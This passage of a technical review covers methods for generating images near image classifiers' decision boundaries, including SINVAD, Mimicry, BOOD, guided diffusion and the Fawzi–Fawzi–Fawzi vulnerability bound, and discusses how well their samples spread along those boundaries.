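Four kinds of network were tested on the images. When their training data included 20,000 AmbiGuess images, their two highest-scoring classes were the intended pair for 95% of the ambiguous MNIST test images and 87% of the FashionMNIST ones. When they were trained only on ordinary images, the figures fell to 32% and 14%. Most AmbiGuess images are therefore not near an ordinary classifier's boundary between the two classes they combine. A set that covered the range of images people find ambiguous could still be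 a poor sample of a particular classifier's boundary.

There is less evidence about people than about networks. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 random images from each data set themselves and found few bad MNIST examples, such as an obvious zero with a faint line inside it. Many of the FashionMNIST images were impossible overlays of two garments. They left a proper experiment with human judges for later work. Cunha and colleagues also relied on manual inspection for GASTeN and found that some of the images confused people.

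AmbiGuess and GASTeN could be useful together. Where a classifier's boundary passes through images that people find clear, the classifier is making avoidable errors on nearby images, and Weiss and colleagues expect training on those images to improve it. Where the images are truly ambiguous, more training data can't settle which class they belong to. Human labels on GASTeN images would distinguish the two cases, but only for the parts of the boundary that GASTeN had reached.

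## Searching a trained generator's latent space for boundary inputs

A trained generator can produce boundary inputs without further training if a search uses the target classifier's outputs to choose the latent vectors. Song and colleagues searched a GAN in this way for misclassified images, while the methods in this section mostly look for inputs that the classifier scores equally for different classes, or for the nearest point where the predicted class changes. The generator keeps the images realistic and the search brings them close to the boundary, so how widely they spread along it depends largely on where the searches start.

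### SINVAD and the nearest change of class

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. It starts from a test image $i_0$ and looks for a decoded image $i$ that the classifier labels differently, while minimizing the latent distance $|E(i) - E(i_0)|$, where $E$ is the encoder.

The search uses a genetic algorithm. It adds random noise to the latent vector of $i_0$ to make a population, decodes every member, and gives an infinitely bad score to any image whose class has not changed. It then swaps coordinates among the members closest to the starting vector and mutates them to form the next generation. An image well past the boundary scores worse than one just past it, so the search is roughly a latent-space version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

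A later paper by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, measured closeness to the boundary by the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Its generated samples had an average gap of 0.064 on MNIST and 0.133 on FashionMNIST, compared with 0.996 and 0.919 for ordinary test images. They are near the boundary, but not nearly as close as DeepDIG's samples, whose gaps are below 0.0001.

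People also found SINVAD's images ambiguous. For each of 100 starting images, Kang and colleagues made one boundary image with SINVAD, one with FGSM and one with the Carlini–Wagner attack, all between the same two classes. About 300 people per data set rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes. Among the original and its three boundary images, SINVAD's was the most confusing in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters. The two ratings added up to about the same total for SINVAD's MNIST images as for real digits, so the images were not confusing merely because they resembled neither class.

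Kang and colleagues' results show that a search can reach some boundaries more often than others, though they didn't measure how the images were spread along a boundary. In one experiment, they made 1,000 attempts to change each digit into each of the other digits. The search turned an eight into a three 987 times, but a seven into a six only 166 times. A tester who ran the same number of searches for every pair would therefore get about six times as many images from the first pair as from the second.

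The success rates can also help detect mislabelled training data. When Kang and colleagues swapped some training labels between two digits, the success rate for that pair tracked small amounts of mislabelling better than the test error did. Detecting mislabelling this way requires searches for every pair of classes, but not an even sample of the boundary between them.

### Mixing styles with Mimicry

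Mimicry, which Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) describe in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, uses a StyleGAN. This kind of GAN turns the random vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$ with several layers, then builds the image from $w$. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. Mixing a car's layers with a truck's in different proportions can therefore combine the car's shape with the truck's colours, or the reverse.

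One search goes as follows:

1. Choose a class, such as "five", and draw a latent vector $w_0$ for it. If the classifier doesn't label the resulting image a five, draw again.
2. Find the class to which the classifier gives the second-highest probability, such as "six", and draw a latent vector $w_g$ for that class.
3. Mix the two vectors layer by layer, with a separate weight $\kappa_l$ for each layer: $w'_l = \kappa_l w_{0,l} + (1 - \kappa_l) w_{g,l}$.
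4. Use an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the weights, feeding each mixed image to the classifier and scoring the result.

With one weight for all layers, the algorithm would search along a straight line in latent space. Separate weights let it look for a tie anywhere in a box with one dimension per layer. The search needs only the classifier's probabilities, not its gradients.

The first of its two objectives compares the probability of the original class with that of the second class $j$:

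$$\frac{|f_1 - f_j|}{f_1 + f_j}.$$

The algorithm minimises this quantity, which is zero at a tie. It equals $|\tanh((Z_1 - Z_j)/2)|$, so it depends only on the gap between the two logits. Weißl and colleagues also describe it as measuring how much of the total probability the two classes hold, but probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same value as 0.35 and 0.35 with 0.3 left for a third class. Like the other closeness penalties, it has the same value everywhere on the boundary, so it can't spread samples along it.

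The second objective rewards novelty by favouring candidates whose mixing weights are far from those of all earlier candidates. Two quite different sets of weights can still give nearly the same image, for example when the source and target have similar colours and the weights differ only in the colour layers.

### What Weißl and colleagues measured

The experiments compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus on MNIST, FashionMNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. The target classifier was always a WideResNet, a large convolutional network. DeepJanus, an earlier tool, represents an image as a vector drawing and moves the control points of its curves. It has no suitable drawing model for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so there were eight comparisons in all.

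Each tool could use up to 15,000 classifier predictions per image. Weißl and colleagues measured closeness to the boundary as the distance from the classifier's list of probabilities to an exact tie between the two intended classes. Unlike the search objective, this measure penalises probability given to a third class. Mimicry's images were significantly closer in seven of the eight comparisons, all except the one with SINVAD on MNIST.

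Mimicry's images also mostly stayed on a boundary of their original class. That class dropped out of the classifier's top two for 7% of the ImageNet images and at most 1% on the other datasets. For SINVAD, the share was 23% on house numbers, 30% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet.

Weißl and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to select every class they recognised in an image, or none. The test included ten images from each tool, and about 20 people per data set gave usable answers. The first three numeric columns are for Mimicry.

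| Data set | Saw original class | Saw target class | Saw any class | SINVAD, any class | DeepJanus, any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 41.7% | 28.0% | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| House numbers | 24.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% | 58.9% | – |
| ImageNet | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% | 70.7% | – |

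On MNIST, people were split between the two classes almost as evenly as the classifier. On CIFAR-10, they saw the original class five times as often as the target, so the classifier should probably have classified many of these images correctly and with confidence. On ImageNet, people recognised some class 71% of the time but one of the two intended classes only 25%. Mixing a shark with a hen, for example, may produce an animal that resembles neither. With only ten images per tool and data set, small differences in the table mean little.

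### Spread across class pairs

Choosing the starting class in advance ensures some spread. Weißl and colleagues asked for ten images from each of ten classes, so every class was a starting point. However, the second class comes from the classifier and can change during the search if another boundary turns out to be closer. If the classifier ranked "one" second for every seven, all ten searches from seven could end on the same boundary. A tester who wanted images from all 45 boundaries between ten classes would have to fix both classes, which would make the search harder for pairs with little in common.

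Weißl and colleagues measured how close the distribution of target classes was to an even one, using a score they call label coverage, where 1 is best. Mimicry's label coverage was significantly higher in three of the eight comparisons. In three others, one against DeepJanus and two against SINVAD, the one-sided p-values were 0.986 or more, so a test in the opposite direction would have favoured the rival tool.

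The score is also flawed because it depends on the order of the classes. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose the original digit is zero, the other digits are in numerical order, and the score is one minus this distance. If half the images target one and half target nine, the score is 0.61. If half target eight and half target nine, it is 0.22, although both sets reach two classes. If every image targets five, it is 0.56, although the set reaches only one class. The share of class pairs reached would be simpler and would not depend on the numbering.

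Weißl and colleagues point out that an even spread of target classes may not be desirable, because some pairs of classes have no meaningful images between them. Adding noise to an image can also give a wide range of labels without producing a useful boundary image.

### Why the samples need not spread within one boundary

Label coverage doesn't measure where the images lie on the boundary between two classes. The experiments produced 100 Mimicry images per data set, or about two for each of the 45 possible pairs of classes. This is far too few to describe the shape or extent of any one boundary, whatever the method.

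More searches would not necessarily even out the samples, because mixing can only combine what the two latent vectors contain. In the example of two Gaussian clouds, the horizontal coordinate can stand for one layer and the height for another. Mixing $(2, 0.5)$ with $(-2, -0.3)$ puts the point on the boundary when the horizontal weight is ½. The height weight can then move the point along the boundary, but only between heights $-0.3$ and $0.5$.

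If the height weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the heights of the mixed points have a standard deviation of 0.82 over many random pairs of starting points. If every height weight is exactly 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 1, the same as in the data. The samples therefore cluster around the middle of the boundary at least as much as the data do.

On CIFAR-10, Weißl and colleagues found that including the novelty objective pushed the mixing weights towards extreme values, while the weights were more evenly distributed without it. This makes sense because points in a box are farthest apart when they are in its corners. In the two-cloud example, extreme weights would keep more of the variety in the starting points, but they would not reach parts of the boundary beyond those points, where an even sample most needs more images.

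Restricting the starting points to make the images more realistic reduces their spread along the boundary. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies the effect of truncation on a search for boundary images. Truncation pulls a StyleGAN's latent vectors towards their average, and stronger truncation gives more realistic but less diverse images. Halving every starting point's distance from the average height in the plane would also halve the standard deviation of the heights along the boundary.

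Another approach searches in more directions from each starting image. LATTE, the method in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), moves a starting image's latent vector towards anchors taken from several other classes. On five data sets and ten classifiers, it exposed more faults and more varied behaviour than earlier latent-space methods. Many of its images stayed close to their starting images in feature space, which helps preserve their meaning but makes coverage depend on the choice of starting images.

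Search is also slow. On the MNIST-sized images, Mimicry took about 79 seconds per 15,000 predictions, and SINVAD took about 3. At 79 seconds per image, one machine would take about 24 years to generate the 9,765,625 points needed to cover a ten-dimensional unit cube at a radius of 0.1. GASTeN's generator produces each image far faster, but its training gives less control over where each image lands.

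### BOOD and images for detecting outliers

BOOD uses boundary samples to teach a classifier to reject images that belong to none of its classes. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, first train an image encoder whose features match the text features that a diffusion model accepts as part of a prompt. The class whose text features are most similar to an image's features becomes the predicted class. BOOD then works in this feature space:

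1. Move the features $z$ of each training image in small steps that raise the classification loss, $z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z \ell)$, and count the steps until the predicted class changes.
2. Keep the 5% of images that need the fewest steps.
3. Move their features across the boundary and two steps further.
4. Put the new features in the prompt in place of the class name, and have Stable Diffusion generate images from them.

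The extra steps are meant to put the images slightly past the boundary. Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps and found two best, since features that go too far enter another class. The images' exact position is uncertain because a generated image may not have the features that went into the prompt. LADDER's decoder has the same problem.

The main measure was the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this share averaged 10.7% for BOOD across five collections of unfamiliar images. It averaged 40.3% for DreamOOD, which generates images from sparsely populated regions of feature space. With 100 ImageNet classes the difference was much smaller, with 35.4% for BOOD and 38.8% for DreamOOD.

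Starting close to the boundary mattered. When Liao and colleagues moved randomly chosen features across the boundary instead of the closest ones, the error on CIFAR-100 was 44.3%. When they used the closest features without moving them, the error was 99.6%, presumably because the detector learned to reject images from known classes.

These experiments test diversity only indirectly. Liao and colleagues varied the share of features kept between 2.5% and 20% and got the best detection with a moderate share. They suggest that keeping too few limits the diversity of the images and that keeping too many brings in features from deep inside a class. Raising the share therefore changes both diversity and closeness to the boundary, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

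Selecting the closest features can also leave whole stretches of the boundary without generated examples. If the data come within 1 unit of one stretch but stay 3 units from another, the closest 5% may all lead to the first, even if the second is just as long. The generated set is also less varied than its size suggests. BOOD generated 100,000 images from 5% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, or 2,500, so each set of features was the starting point for 40 images on average. A diffusion model can draw different pictures from one prompt, but this changes details around a single point in feature space.

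### Steering a diffusion model towards a tie

In the diffusion procedure that *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* uses, every denoising step includes a small correction that depends on the classifier:

$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) - \gamma\, \nabla_{x_t} \ell(f(x_t)).$$

The loss $\ell$ determines where the correction moves the images. Using the negative log-probability of a class moves them toward clear examples of that class, while using the squared gap $g^2$ between two class scores moves them toward ties. An ideal sampler using the squared gap would draw from the density derived earlier, proportional to $p\,e^{-\beta g^2}$, with $\beta$ set by the strength of the correction, so its samples would be just as uneven.

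Ordinary steering pushes the developing image away from decision boundaries rather than toward them. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found this for both standard ways of making a diffusion model draw a requested class, one of which uses a separate classifier while the other compares the model's own predictions with and without the class label. A large collection of images from a model steered this way should therefore contain even fewer boundary inputs than the training data. Zhao and Schwing add a correction step after generation to bring the output closer to real data, mainly around the boundaries.

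Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, reverse the usual steering to generate rare images of a class. They change the sampling density to

$$\tilde p(x_t \mid y) \propto p(x_t \mid y)\; f_y(x_t)^{-a}\; f_y(\hat x_0)^{b},$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the model's current estimate of the finished image. The factor with exponent $-a$ pushes the noisy image towards lower confidence in class $y$. The factor with exponent $b$ pulls the estimated result back towards that class, which keeps it recognisable.

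On small ImageNet images, the unmodified diffusion model had a recall of 0.63 and an FID of 2.1. Two settings of the new method increased variety slightly, raising recall to 0.65 and 0.67, but made the output less similar overall to real images, with FID worsening to 3.0 and 4.2. An earlier method that trains additional networks reached a recall of 0.68 with an FID of 5.7. However, recall compares the output with real photographs, most of which are not near a boundary.

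Rare images are not always boundary images either. In the two-cloud example, the point $(4, 0)$ is rarer than $(0, 0)$, but the classifier classifies it with high confidence. Singh and colleagues use the classifier's gradient to look for rare images, so the push towards low confidence alone would move a point in the right-hand cloud left, towards the boundary, but not up or down. It would therefore add no variety along the boundary.

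### The bound of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi

Latent searches can often reach a boundary with a small step, and a theorem explains why. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that images come from a smooth generator, $x = g(z)$, where $z$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. In the simplest version, smoothness means that moving the latent vector by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times as much. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from an image to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. If no class has more than half the total probability, then for any classifier

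$$P\big(r(x) \le \eta\big) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2 / 2L^2}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$, the right-hand side is 0.83, so at least 83% of images are within $2L$ of a generated image with another label. Whether $2L$ is a small distance depends on the typical length of an image. If the images are scaled so that this length matches that of the latent vectors, about $\sqrt d$, and $L = 1$, then the distance is a fifth of an image's typical length for $d = 100$ and a fiftieth for $d = 10{,}000$.

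The proof uses the fact that, under a Gaussian distribution, among regions of latent space with the same probability, those with a flat boundary gain the least probability when expanded to include every point within a fixed distance. If a flat boundary divides latent space into two equally likely classes, 68% of latent vectors are within 1 of it, and a boundary of any other shape would have more vectors that close. With ten equally likely classes, a more detailed version of the bound shows that at least 89% are within 1 of a change of class.

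Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with real classifiers, using a GAN trained to generate house numbers from 100 latent dimensions. According to the bound, the quarter of the images closest to the decision boundary should need a latent step of at most 1.6% of a typical latent vector's length to cross it. For three trained networks, the measured figure was between 0.61% and 0.66%. The bound was looser in pixel space, where it was 36% of an image's typical length and the measured distances were 3.1% to 3.3%.

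Boundary points that the generator cannot produce were even closer. For the simplest house-number network, the corresponding distance fell from 3.3% to 0.39% when the search could use any image. A latent search therefore misses many of the small perturbations that concern a defender, even if it covers the boundary among realistic images well.

The theorem guarantees that most images are near some boundary point, but large parts of the boundary may still be far from any image. For example, suppose $d = 2$ and the boundary is the vertical axis of latent space. Moving each latent vector to the nearest boundary point leaves its vertical coordinate unchanged, so the resulting points cluster around the centre, as in the two-cloud example.

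The boundary could also include a circle of radius 0.1 around $(5, 0)$, inside which the classifier gives the other label. The circle's circumference is about 0.63. Fewer than one in ten million random latent vectors fall within 0.1 of the disc it encloses, while about one in fifty fall within 0.1 of a segment of the same length at the center of the axis. The bound holds equally well with or without the circle, because nearly every image is close enough to the axis.

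A more complicated boundary can be easier to reach from a random latent vector but harder to cover. Fawzi and colleagues consider a checkerboard that divides latent space into unit cubes with alternating labels. They show that at least a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta)^d$ of latent vectors lie within $\eta$ of a change of label. In 100 dimensions, at least 95% are within 0.03, compared with 2.4% for a single flat boundary. A search could start almost anywhere and find a boundary point immediately, but about $10^{30}$ cubes meet at the origin alone, so no feasible number of searches could visit them all.
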